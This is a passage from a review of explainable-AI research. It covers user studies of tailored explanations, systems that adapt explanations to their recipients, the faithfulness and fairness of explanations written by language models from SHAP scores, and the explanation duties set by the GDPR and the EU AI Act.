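Most of the evidence for these methods consists of theorems, worked examples and counts of precedents, which don't measure whether the explanations help anyone. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are only a proxy for how well an explanation justifies a prediction, and say that measuring this would require a usability study. Prakken and Ratsma also call for experiments with people, and cite an earlier study in which case-based explanations seemed less just than other kinds.

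Surveys of argumentation more widely make the same complaint. Čyras and colleagues wrote in 2021 that some properties of these explanations may need testing with users. In *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024) called the lack of user studies a "crucial gap" and also criticised the shortage of working software.

If a study of AF-CBA drew its cases at random from the full Churn data, more than 90 per cent of the explanations would contain a precedent with no relevant differences, so participants would rarely see an argument. The study would mostly test whether people like being shown a similar customer. To test the argumentation, researchers would have to select non-trivial cases and compare the full dialogue with the precedent alone. They could also include some wrong predictions and measure whether the dialogue helps people notice them.

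## Studies of whether different people need different explanations

Tomsett et al., Arrieta et al. and Langer et al. did not test their frameworks with people either. All three assume that different people need different explanations. This matters in practice only if people differ in what they want to know or in how they read the same explanation, and if an explanation tailored to them works better than one written for everybody. Interviews and experiments provide a fair amount of evidence that people differ, but much less that tailoring the explanation helps.

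### What people in different jobs ask for

In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people from 20 companies about when they needed to understand a model and who else was involved. From the interviews, they identified three roles. Builders design and test a model, breakers (domain experts, product managers and auditors) look for faults in it, and consumers use its outputs. As in Tomsett et al.'s framework, one person can hold several roles.

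People in different roles wanted different things. Builders wanted to trace errors to their cause and compare versions of a model. A data scientist in healthcare said doctors wanted a prediction to come with the five things they always look at, not a ranking of 200 features. Bank staff who dealt with customers wanted reasons they could act on, because they had an interest in getting refused loans approved. One participant said these staff were often more curious about a refusal than the customer was.

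Much of the work was explaining models to other people. Data scientists wrote documents for auditors, discussed features with business staff and had to win colleagues' trust before anyone would use their models. This supports Langer et al.'s point that one person's understanding often depends on someone else's ability to explain. However, 17 of the 22 participants were data scientists or machine learning engineers, so most of the evidence about consumers is what builders believe about them. The study mentions loan applicants only as people to whom someone else must justify a refusal.

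*Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?*, a case study by Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo (2021), has the same limit. Over six months, they held nine interviews with seven employees of a Nordic start-up developing software to score the severity of COVID-19 from lung X-rays. The employees described different concerns for developers, the medical experts who check the model, the clinicians who make decisions, and patients. The product owner expected a radiologist to find common abnormalities unaided and to want a quick risk score, whereas a junior doctor in an emergency department might need help finding them. Suresh et al. complained that lists of roles hide this kind of difference.

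Gerlings and colleagues conclude that people who work more closely with the model need more accurate explanations, and that patients may be better served by less accurate explanations that are easier to follow. But no hospital had yet tested the software, and the researchers interviewed no patients and none of the radiologists or intensive-care doctors who were meant to use it, so the claim about patients is a guess. The best first-hand evidence comes from a young doctor who labelled images for the company. The doctor wanted to know the threshold at which the software classified an X-ray as abnormal, and remarked that you can ask a colleague why he suspects pneumonia but can't ask the software.

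Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, found less support for sorting people by role. They interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed, bought, evaluated or used AI systems. Only about half said they wanted explanations, and better ones than they usually got, although the researchers had expected all of them to. Four said that they, or others in some roles, did not need the technical details. Many wanted to change the inputs and see what happened, and to be able to ask an engineer they trusted.

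Lawyers, procurement staff, programme managers and policy makers all needed to know a system's assumptions and limits. Other needs were specific to particular jobs. Trainers needed a stock of borderline cases to teach with, and system integrators needed detail about the system's internals.

Nearly all of these professionals had held more than one role, which may be why their wants overlapped. A developer who used to be an end-user will probably remember what end-users need. All 18 had postgraduate degrees, and none spoke as someone affected by an AI decision. The study is good evidence against writing a separate explanation for every job title, but not evidence that a loan officer and a refused applicant need the same explanation.

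### How AI knowledge changes the reading of an explanation

Interviews about what explanations people want can't show how they will interpret the ones they get. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed the same explanations to 96 students taking a university AI course and to 83 people, recruited online, who knew nothing about AI or programming. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet while robots crossed a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The three robots moved identically and differed only in how they commented on their moves. After watching each robot succeed and fail, participants ranked the three by how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired and how much they deserved a second chance.

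| Robot's comments | Ranking by AI students | Ranking by people without AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for each move, in plain language | Above both others on all five qualities | Above plain statements only on friendliness; above numbers on everything except intelligence |
| Plain statements such as "I will move right" | More understandable and friendly than numbers | Above numbers on everything except intelligence |
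| Unlabelled numbers | More intelligent than plain statements | No less intelligent than the others |

The numbers were the algorithm's estimates of how good each possible move was. They could show which move the robot rated highest, but not why. Many students still believed they could use the numbers to find faults, including students who had no idea what the numbers meant. Some people without AI knowledge were impressed because they could not understand the numbers, which they took as a sign of intelligence.

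This is the best evidence for Arrieta et al.'s premise that the same details mean different things to different audiences. It also shows that relying on an audience's skills is risky, because the students' training made the numbers seem useful without making the robot's behaviour clear. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the robot that gave reasons, so a designer who needed one explanation for both groups could have used that robot's. All of these results are opinions, since nobody had to predict or correct what a robot did.

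*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often participants switched to an AI's suggestion after making their own choice. When people without AI experience saw a text explanation, they switched in 76.7 per cent of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, but also in 73.3 per cent of cases where its suggestion was misleading. For people with AI experience who saw a bar chart, the figures were 53.0 and 59.0 per cent. Text most often misled people without experience, while bar charts most often misled people with it.

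The exact percentages for such subgroups are somewhat uncertain, but the groups did respond differently. Neither the text nor the bar charts helped the group in question tell good advice from bad, so a company that tailored explanations by giving each group the format it found most convincing could easily increase the number of mistakes.

Nimmo and colleagues tested people's understanding of a system that labels toxic comments and found that AI experience made no detectable difference. Each extra decade of age was associated with a score about 0.6 points lower on the 15-point test, and age and personality together explained about 11 per cent of the variation between people. Nobody rated their AI experience above 6 out of 10, so the study provides little evidence about experts. Ehsan and colleagues had deliberately compared two extremes of AI knowledge. AI knowledge may therefore matter when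 comparing engineers with the public but not when comparing members of the public with each other, in which case a bank would gain little by sorting its applicants this way.

### Whether explanations improve decisions at all

Tailoring explanations is useful only if explanations can help people at all. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Neither result depended significantly on whether the AI gave an explanation.

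Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests why people and AI sometimes work badly together. It used the same interface for several tasks, and the AI was equally accurate on two of them.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, a recipient's knowledge of the subject matters a lot, which fits Suresh et al.'s decision to record it separately from knowledge of machine learning. It would also mean that the people who most need help are the hardest to help with explanations.

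A survey of user studies in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations of single predictions did not significantly improve performance compared with showing how confident the AI was. A loan officer might therefore do as well with a probability of default as with a chart of the features behind it.

The results for generative AI are somewhat different. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. People again did better with AI than without it, but the two together again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. This time, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation, a statistically significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, because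 the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. Because it concerns generative AI, the finding also does not overturn the earlier result for the scoring models and classifiers that the four frameworks mainly address.

Neither analysis compared tailored with uniform explanations. An average effect near zero could result from explanations helping some people and hindering others, as advocates of tailoring would expect. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues thought the effect of an explanation probably depends on other features of the situation, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. Their results count against the claim that adding an explanation generally improves decisions, but leave open whether a well-tailored one would.

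### Tailored explanations compared with uniform ones

Experiments that compare the two directly are still hard to find. The clearest success is *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), which tested explanations of recommendations on 122 people. The researchers used each person's earlier interpretations to work out how that person tends to organise information, then arranged the sentences of new explanations to match. People understood these explanations better than ones arranged in any of three other ways. The experiment tested comprehension instead of asking people whether they felt they understood, so it is fairly strong evidence that personal tailoring can work.

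But none of the frameworks proposes this kind of tailoring. It changed the order of the information, using a record of the person's past behaviour rather than their role, goals or level of expertise. An online shop could collect such a record, but a bank that refuses an applicant after a single meeting could not.

*ReLay* (2026) compared two kinds of plain-language summary, so it bears only indirectly on AI decisions. Experts wrote one kind, which was the same for every reader, while a language model personalised the other interactively, using the reader's questions. On average, readers understood more with the personalised summaries. Some of the benefit may have come from being able to ask questions, which the professionals studied by Hoffman and colleagues also valued, and the comparison can't separate this from the effect of personalisation. The benefits did not vary systematically with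 readers' demographic characteristics, health or familiarity with the subject, so this result gives designers no reason to group readers by those characteristics.

*Mind the Prompt* (2026) comes closest to testing an audience list. A language model adapted explanations of task plans in construction and agriculture for AI experts, domain experts or non-experts. Understanding tended to be higher with the adapted explanations than with the initial ones. The researchers also asked participants which of the three profiles each of 72 explanations was meant for. They answered correctly 49.8 per cent of the time for construction and 62.4 per cent for agriculture, compared with about 33 per cent expected from guessing. Explanations for non-experts were the hardest to recognise. If people often can't tell the non-expert version from the others, the tailoring has probably not changed much for the readers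 with the least knowledge, although an explanation can suit non-experts without being recognisable as written for them.

To show that tailoring helps, a study also has to find that tailored explanations work better than a good uniform one, not just better than a bad one or none. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, the useful explanations were not tailored to individual participants but still helped people more than placebo explanations did.

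### Liking an explanation and being helped by it

People usually tailor an explanation by asking its intended recipients what they want or which of several versions they prefer. This works only if people like the explanations that help them. In *ReLay*, readers rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about, including ease of understanding, but these ratings were almost unrelated to their scores on the comprehension test. The correlations were at most 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

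Nimmo and colleagues found the same gap for explanations of an AI system, with a correlation of only 0.01 between how well people thought they understood the system and how well they did on the test. Trust in the system was weakly correlated with feeling that they understood it (0.20) and barely correlated with actual understanding (0.03). As in the placebo experiments, a feeling of understanding seems to increase trust more than actual understanding does, which is a problem for Langer et al.'s model.

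Even an explanation that recipients helped to design may not affect what they do. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports on software developed with experts in the field. Participants welcomed its explanations and looked at them, and those who found the system easier to explain also tended to trust it more. But the explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted the software's recommendations or how confident they were in their decisions. The researchers think the explanations were not prominent or concise enough. However, a good explanation could also leave the acceptance rate unchanged if it led people to accept more of the right recommendations and equally fewer of the wrong ones. Testing this would require knowing which recommendations were right.

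Case-based explanations may help people even when people dislike them. Binns and colleagues (2018) studied how people judge the justice of algorithmic decisions and found that case-based explanations could seem less just than other styles. In defence of case-based explanations, Prakken and Ratsma suggest that people may find them less just than other styles because they understand them better. For example, an applicant who learns that the bank refused her because she resembles one earlier borrower who defaulted may reasonably think that this is a poor basis for a decision, whereas a list of feature scores might hide how the comparison works.

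If Prakken and Ratsma are right, a low justice rating could mean that the explanation worked. But this is only a conjecture, and justice ratings alone can't confirm it. Researchers would also have to test whether people understood the case-based explanations better, and whether the decisions they called unjust were actually flawed.

The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that explanations by rule or by example often made people rely more on predictions, even incorrect ones. This is compatible with the finding about justice, because the person who uses a prediction is not always the person it affects. A loan officer who sees a similar borrower who defaulted may go along with a mistaken refusal, and the applicant who sees the same case may resent it. Prakken and Ratsma's dialogue also includes objections and counterexamples, which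 might make the officer more careful, but in their data on telecom customers, most explanations would contain no objection.

### How the frameworks' claims stand up

The evidence bears on the frameworks unevenly, and it is strongest on how people read explanations.

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People in different roles need different explanations (Tomsett et al.) | Partly supported. Professionals' wants differ, but they overlap more than a role list suggests |
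| The same explanation can be clear to one audience and not to another (Arrieta et al.) | Supported for perceptions when groups differ greatly in AI knowledge; little sign of it among the general public |
| Explanations satisfy people by improving their understanding (Langer et al.) | Weakened. Ratings and trust hardly follow tested understanding |
| Designers should fit explanations to what each person knows (Suresh et al.) | Largely untested. The clearest success used people's past interpretations instead |
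| Arguments from precedents help people assess a decision (Prakken and Ratsma) | Untested. Simpler explanations by example can increase reliance on wrong predictions |

The largest gap in these studies concerns the people affected by AI decisions. The interviewees were professionals, and the experiments mostly measured how well people understood an explanation, how they rated it or whether they followed the AI's advice. An applicant who wants to challenge a bank's refusal has to find a fault in the decision and persuade someone at the bank to correct it. None of these studies followed anyone through that process, so it is unknown whether a tailored explanation would make a challenge more likely to succeed.

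## Systems that fit an explanation to its recipient

Several research groups have tried to develop procedures that use knowledge about recipients to produce explanations. Some of their systems choose among existing explanation methods, and others use a language model to rewrite one method's output for a particular reader.

### Arguing about which method to use

*Clash of the Explainers* (Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou, 2023) proposes a system that weighs arguments for and against each explanation method. The system starts with a description of what the recipient knows, values and needs, and a list of each method's strengths and weaknesses. A reasoning program then applies Dung's theory of arguments that attack one another, which Prakken and Ratsma also use.

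In one example, an estate agency's model has priced a house lower than the seller hoped, and she wants to know why. The agency can use either LIME or a counterfactual explanation. It likes cheap methods, but trustworthiness matters more to it because customers have begun to doubt its services.

| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Shortness | Use a method if its explanations are short |
| Cost | Do not use a method if it is expensive to compute |
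| Trust | Use a method if it is trustworthy |
| Stability | A method is trustworthy if it is stable |
| Manipulation | A method is not trustworthy if someone can manipulate it to mislead people |

The agency also ranks the rules. Cost beats Shortness, Trust beats Cost, and Manipulation beats Stability. To find out whether to reject LIME, the program works through the conflicts:

1. Shortness supports LIME and Cost opposes it. Cost wins, because the agency ranks it higher.
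2. Trust also supports LIME, and it would beat Cost.
3. Manipulation attacks Trust, because researchers have shown that LIME can hide a model's biases.
4. Nothing attacks Manipulation, so Trust falls. Cost is then safe and defeats Shortness.

The Cost and Manipulation arguments remain undefeated, so the agency should not use LIME. A second query supports using counterfactuals, so the agency can tell the seller that one more balcony would have got her the price she wanted.

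However, the facts listed in the paper do not support this result. The paper lists LIME as cheap and counterfactuals as not cheap, so Cost counts against counterfactuals but not against LIME. The only rule that applies to LIME is Shortness, which favours it. Trust doesn't support counterfactuals, because the paper doesn't list them as stable. The rules as printed would therefore yield LIME. LIME's vulnerability to manipulation makes no difference, because no rule forbids an untrustworthy method. One could repair the example by adding such a rule, ranking it above Shortness, and stating that counterfactuals are stable. That last claim is debatable, since many different changes to a house might raise its price enough.

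The mistake also shows an advantage of the approach. Anyone can work through these rules and find the error, which wouldn't be possible if the designer had simply preferred counterfactuals. Methnani and colleagues want recipients to see the reasoning so that the designer's assumptions are in the open. But the seller, who wanted an explanation that was easy to follow, can't change the agency's ranking, which puts its computing costs ahead of shortness.

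Prakken and Ratsma use arguments as the content of the explanation. With their method, the seller might read why her house resembles one that missed its target price, and she could dispute the comparison. In the estate agency's system, the arguments concern only the choice of explanation method. They could help her object to getting a counterfactual, but they don't explain why the house is worth less than she hoped.

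Methnani and colleagues assume that an accurate description of the recipient is available, though this is the hardest part to obtain. They have not built the system or tested it with anyone. If no argument survives, the system would show a default explanation, because they think some explanation is better than none, which the placebo experiments give reason to doubt.

### Reusing explanations that worked before

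Methnani and colleagues choose a single method because combining incompatible ones can mislead people. The iSee platform is based on the opposite view, that one explanation is often not enough even for one person. It helps designers of AI systems combine several methods into an explanation strategy (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, *iSee*, 2024). It stores earlier strategies as cases and recommends one that people have used in a similar situation.

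A case has three parts:

- The *description* covers the AI system and its recipients, including the type of data, the kind of model, the questions recipients ask and how much they know.
- The *solution* is the strategy, stored as a tree that links questions to explanation methods.
- The *outcome* is the recipients' average rating of the experience for learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement.

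In one strategy for images, a person who asks a "why" question first gets a heatmap. If they want to check it against another kind of explanation, they see the most similar images in the data. If they are still unsatisfied and ask a "what" question, they get scores from a second feature-relevance method.

To find a case for a new system, iSee first discards every case with a different type of data. It then compares the new description q with each remaining case c, one attribute at a time, and averages the results over all n attributes:

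sim(q, c) = (1/n) Σⱼ simⱼ(q, c)

The comparison depends on the attribute. For the AI task and the kind of model, the score reflects how close the two entries are in a classification tree. For the recipients' questions, it is the share of the new questions that the old case also covers. Most other attributes score 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Suppose two cases are compared on four attributes. The task is identical (1), the models are closely related (0.8), the old case covers two of the three new questions (0.67), and the recipients' knowledge of the subject differs (0). The similarity is the average of these scores, about 0.62.

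The example also shows a weakness, because a strategy written for experts can score well for novices if the two AI systems are alike. Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon (2024), in *A Practical Exploration of the Convergence of Case-Based Reasoning*, list 13 attributes, of which only five describe the recipient. They mention that weights can vary, so a designer could make the recipient count for more. The platform started with 18 cases drawn from 50 papers, so once iSee has discarded cases with the wrong type of data, the best match may not be close.

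When the best match leaves some questions unanswered, iSee takes the missing branches from other similar cases. It also warns the designer about methods that will not work with their model and suggests substitutes. Recipients then try the strategy through a chatbot and rate it. The designer revises the strategy if they are dissatisfied; otherwise, iSee can store it as a new case.

Wijekoon and colleagues illustrate this with software that detects fractures in X-rays. Its designer described two groups, clinicians who use it to make decisions and managers who check that it complies with regulations. For the clinicians, iSee found three cases that combined feature relevance with similar images. The designer could then swap individual methods.

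The researchers evaluated the platform by watching six designers, three from companies and three from universities, describe their own AI systems and get a strategy. This took 26 minutes on average, and all six needed prompting at some stage. In a questionnaire, the designers rated iSee above the average of 163 other products for attractiveness, clarity and efficiency, but below it for dependability, partly because they worried about security. The designers from companies spent most of their time describing what recipients wanted, while those from universities spent most of theirs on the model's settings.

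The study shows that designers can use iSee, but not that the recommended explanations help recipients, because no recipients took part. The outcomes that iSee stores are ratings, which in earlier experiments were largely unrelated to whether people understood. The platform could therefore collect explanations that people like but don't necessarily understand. Adding a short comprehension test to the chatbot would make the stored outcomes more useful.

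### Matching methods to needs by hand

Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, doubt that anyone can work out general rules for matching needs to methods. One property of a method may serve several needs, and a word such as "privacy" can mean hiding the model, some of its inputs or other people's records. Vermeire and colleagues instead have an expert match needs to methods, and they provide documents to make this work systematic.

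Researchers fill in an identity card for each explanation method, recording facts such as which models it works with, how closely it follows the model, and whether repeated runs give the same answer. They deliberately leave out which needs the method serves. For each new project, an expert uses a questionnaire to fill in a second card with the recipient's needs and constraints. The expert then compares the cards, chooses a method, and writes down the reasons and any unmet needs.

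The questions cover whether the recipient wants to understand one case or the whole system, whether they want to know how to change the decision, whether the explanation may be an approximation, and whether they can see other people's records. The house seller might answer that she wants to know what would raise the price, that she will not accept an approximation, and that the advice has to be realistic. The agency might add that it can't disclose other sales. These answers rule out LIME, because it is an approximation, and similar past cases, because they would disclose other sales. They point to a counterfactual limited to changes she could make, which is the same choice the estate agency made, but for reasons that concern the seller.

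The questionnaire also asks whether a transparent model would do instead, which Rudin would ask first. Vermeire and colleagues described the procedure as work in progress. They were still interviewing people about their needs and had not tested the matching, so it is unknown whether two experts with the same cards would choose the same method. But a bank with a few groups of recipients could already use the procedure, since it needs only the cards and someone who knows the methods.

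### Explanations written by language models

The chosen explanation method may still give the recipient a column of SHAP scores. Many recent systems have a large language model turn such scores into an explanation in ordinary prose.

Readers tend to like written explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which general users found them more convincing than SHAP scores alone in 93 per cent of cases. The explanations also tended to improve users' understanding of the model considerably, but did not change how often they agreed with it. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that detects fake reviews, people rated written explanations above highlighted words on all six qualities they were asked about. The advantage was largest for understandability (1.29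 standard deviations) and smallest for mental effort (0.66).

These comparisons show that prose suits most people better than raw output, but not whether text written for their own audience suits them better than text written for another. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with predictions of diabetes and stroke. Its system, XstrAI, puts the prediction and its SHAP scores on a fixed card, so that patients, clinicians and data scientists all get explanations based on the same evidence. One language model plans the text for the audience, a second writes it, and a third checks it and can return it up to twice.

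Independent judges consistently matched the texts to their intended audience. Language models and target readers preferred XstrAI to all 11 alternatives for explanations aimed at patients and clinicians. For data scientists, they preferred a single prompt that named the audience, so XstrAI's added complexity seems worthwhile mainly for readers who need the evidence put into other terms. The experiment does not establish that patients understood more.

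*PONTE* adjusts its texts to individual readers. It represents a reader's preferences for technical language, length, depth and practical advice as four numbers. It starts with values for a typical patient, clinician, loan applicant or bank officer, and updates them after each piece of feedback. Seventeen people judged the texts, and their ratings of the style closely followed the intended settings. But they were playing the four roles, and nine of them were computer scientists. The four with a background in economics or finance were the least satisfied, which is a concern because the system is meant to serve bank officers.

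A language model can also answer follow-up questions. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, mention TalkToModel, which lets people discuss an explanation. A study cited in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* found that non-experts prefer such conversations to a fixed explanation. Conversation suits the frameworks well because recipients show what they need through their questions, so their needs don't have to be guessed from their role. It also creates more text that could be wrong, like the income target in Herrera's example.

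#### Plausible falsehoods

The most detailed evidence on faithfulness comes from Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about 400 people in four data sets on loans, jobs and education. Each model received the three most important features with their SHAP scores. The table shows how often each model's text correctly described whether a feature counted for or against the person.

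| Language model | All four data sets | Loan applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 60.5% |

In 86 per cent of the errors, the text presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. The loan data contain several features that sound bad but lowered the predicted risk, such as having no current account or no known savings. GPT-4o mini never described these correctly. An applicant who read its explanation might spend a year building up savings, even though having no known savings had counted in her favour.

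Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found the same error in a text by a very small language model, which reversed the direction of three of the four factors it received. One text shows only that the failure can happen, but their other measurements help to explain it. In their credit model, the more common direction of income's influence held for only 53 per cent of applicants, so a language model that relies on what usually seems true of income will often be wrong about a particular person.

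More capable models make fewer of these mistakes, and newer ones will probably make fewer still. But a lender that doesn't want to send customers' details to another company may prefer to run a small model itself, and the small models were the least faithful.

#### When personal details make the explanation worse

A language model needs information about readers to fit a text to them. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested the effect of including attributes such as sex, race and health, which the scoring models had not used. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained rejections from law school, it told 38 per cent of non-white applicants that attributes such as race had played no part, compared with 12 per cent of white applicants. The texts had a limit of 250 words, and those with this well-meant assurance covered less than half as much of the applicant's other information, so non-white applicants received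 less explanation of their own cases.

GPT-4o mini told some students in poor health that their health had affected the prediction, although its instructions said otherwise. Withholding the attributes removed most differences of this kind, but not those caused by errors about other features. In the data on employees, the same language model correctly described the direction of the most important feature for 70 per cent of men but only 37 per cent of women, mainly because it misread a level of work experience that was more common among women.

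Every model showed significant differences between groups, except the two most faithful ones when the attributes were withheld. This is a problem for frameworks that recommend describing the recipient in detail. A designer can reduce the risk by telling the language model what the reader wants to know and how technical the text should be, but not who the reader is.

#### Checking the text

Pratama and Tseng restricted their model to the most important factors and gave it writing instructions, but still conclude that someone has to check the finished text. He and Martens built such a check. A language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, and a simple program compares them with the SHAP scores. The model that wrote the text then revises it using a list of the errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every language-model role, the number of unfaithful texts fell from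 30 out of 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. The starting texts were the worst of four batches, which left plenty of room for improvement.

More elaborate feedback did not help. When another language model also explained how to correct the errors, 9 unfaithful texts remained. When a further model suggested ways to make the text flow better, the texts ordered factors by importance less accurately in four of the five data sets. A smoother text can put a minor factor first because that factor makes a better opening.

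PONTE's check compares the numbers in the text with the original explanation, and all of its final texts passed. Even without revision, 96 to 99 per cent had passed, so revision improved completeness more, from 80 to 99 per cent in one test on diabetes. Checking numbers can miss errors in the wording. XstrAI's reviewer caught such an error in a text for a stroke patient, which listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had pushed the model towards a negative one.

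All of these checks compare the text with the SHAP scores, not with the model that made the decision. If the scores are inaccurate, a text that passes will repeat the inaccuracy in more convincing language. PONTE explicitly assumes that the underlying explanation is reliable. A bank that uses such a system therefore has to check the scores separately.

### Assistants and agents

The systems described so far each explain a model that makes one kind of prediction, and their designers can list the recipients of the explanations in advance. A general-purpose assistant answers questions on almost any subject, and its user often holds several of Tomsett et al.'s roles. Someone who asks whether to fix their mortgage rate for two years or five is the operator who enters the question, the executor who makes the choice and the decision-subject affected by it. If the provider trains later models on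 the conversation, the user may also become a data-subject.

A patient who uses a health assistant alone holds several roles, like the driver with a route-planning app in Tomsett et al., but the patient's roles can call for different explanations. Herrera recommends reassuring, everyday language for patients, which may suit someone whose doctor has already checked the advice. A patient alone with the assistant is also an executor, who has to decide whether to follow the advice and needs to know how it could be wrong. It would be safer to start with what an executor needs, in words a patient can understand.

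Assistants also explain their own answers, but there are no SHAP scores to check these explanations against. One can still test whether an explanation helps people or other models predict what the assistant will do next, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that it does. On the paper's measure of this benefit, the language model Qwen3-32B scored 35.6 per cent, and inconsistency in its answers limited its possible score to 77.8 per cent. Some explanations caused all five of the models being tested as predictors to predict wrongly, and a user has no easy way to recognise these explanations.

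An AI agent carrying out tasks for someone can hold a role itself. Tomsett and colleagues anticipated this by defining roles for agents in general, not only people. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find her a loan. The agent enters her details into several lenders' systems, which makes it an operator. If it also accepts an offer, it is the executor, and she is only the decision-subject. If it has to ask her first, she is the executor and needs the explanation before she decides. The roles therefore depend on what she has allowed the agent to do, and they can change during the task.

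A lender's explanation might then go to the agent first. The agent could use all 23 feature scores without a friendly summary, but the woman would learn only what it passed on. A mistake in the agent's summary would look to her like the lender's mistake. She would need the lender's original explanation to find out which of them was wrong.

Agents can also be examiners. XstrAI's reviewer already does part of an examiner's job when it rejects a text that misstates the evidence. However, it is part of the system it checks, so it would not count as an independent auditor. XstrAI keeps its plans, drafts and reviews, so an outside examiner could check what the reviewer approved.

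## European law on who is owed an explanation

The four frameworks rest mainly on researchers' judgments about who needs an explanation. European law is a useful check on them because it specifies who must explain and to whom. The two most relevant laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems much like other products and is taking effect in stages.

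### A refused phone contract

The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data, and calls that person the data subject. If a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects, the controller must give the data subject "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require this information even if nobody asks for it, while Article 15 lets the person request it. Article 22 allows such decisions only when a contract makes them necessary, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human involvement, give their view and contest the decision.

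These articles do not mention a right to an explanation of a decision. The phrase appears only in a recital, part of the introduction that sets out the law's aims. The Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless recognised such a right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency later told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

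The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the real assessment differed from the one the agency had described, the agency had to explain the difference. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor an account of every step is enough. The Court added that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

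An explanation under Article 15 must therefore be both faithful and clear to its recipient, whereas Arrieta et al.'s definition explicitly requires only clarity. The Court also held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision, a purpose that neither Arrieta et al. nor Langer et al. included in their lists.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from telling CK more. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought CK needed the formula, her value for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers to check the agency's account. The Court of Justice did not give her a direct right to all this. A controller that believes information is secret or contains other people's data must give it to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. CK might therefore have to rely on a judge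 to check the explanation for her. This is still better than letting the system's owner control access, as Tomsett et al. suggested.

### The AI Act's duties and dates

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts its own name on it. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. These include systems listed in Annex III, which covers credit scoring, and certain systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

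Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems clear enough for deployers to interpret and use properly. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions based on most of the systems in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's right, it also covers decisions that a human makes with the help of a system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

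| Provision | Who must explain | To whom | What | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Controller | Data subject | Logic and likely consequences of a fully automated decision | In effect |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Controller | Data subject who asks | The same, including the procedure actually applied | In effect |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | How to interpret and use the system's output | Starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products |
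| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | In effect on paper since 2 August 2026, but probably not yet usable |

Article 13 would have applied to Annex III systems from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended *Article 113* of the AI Act keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions.

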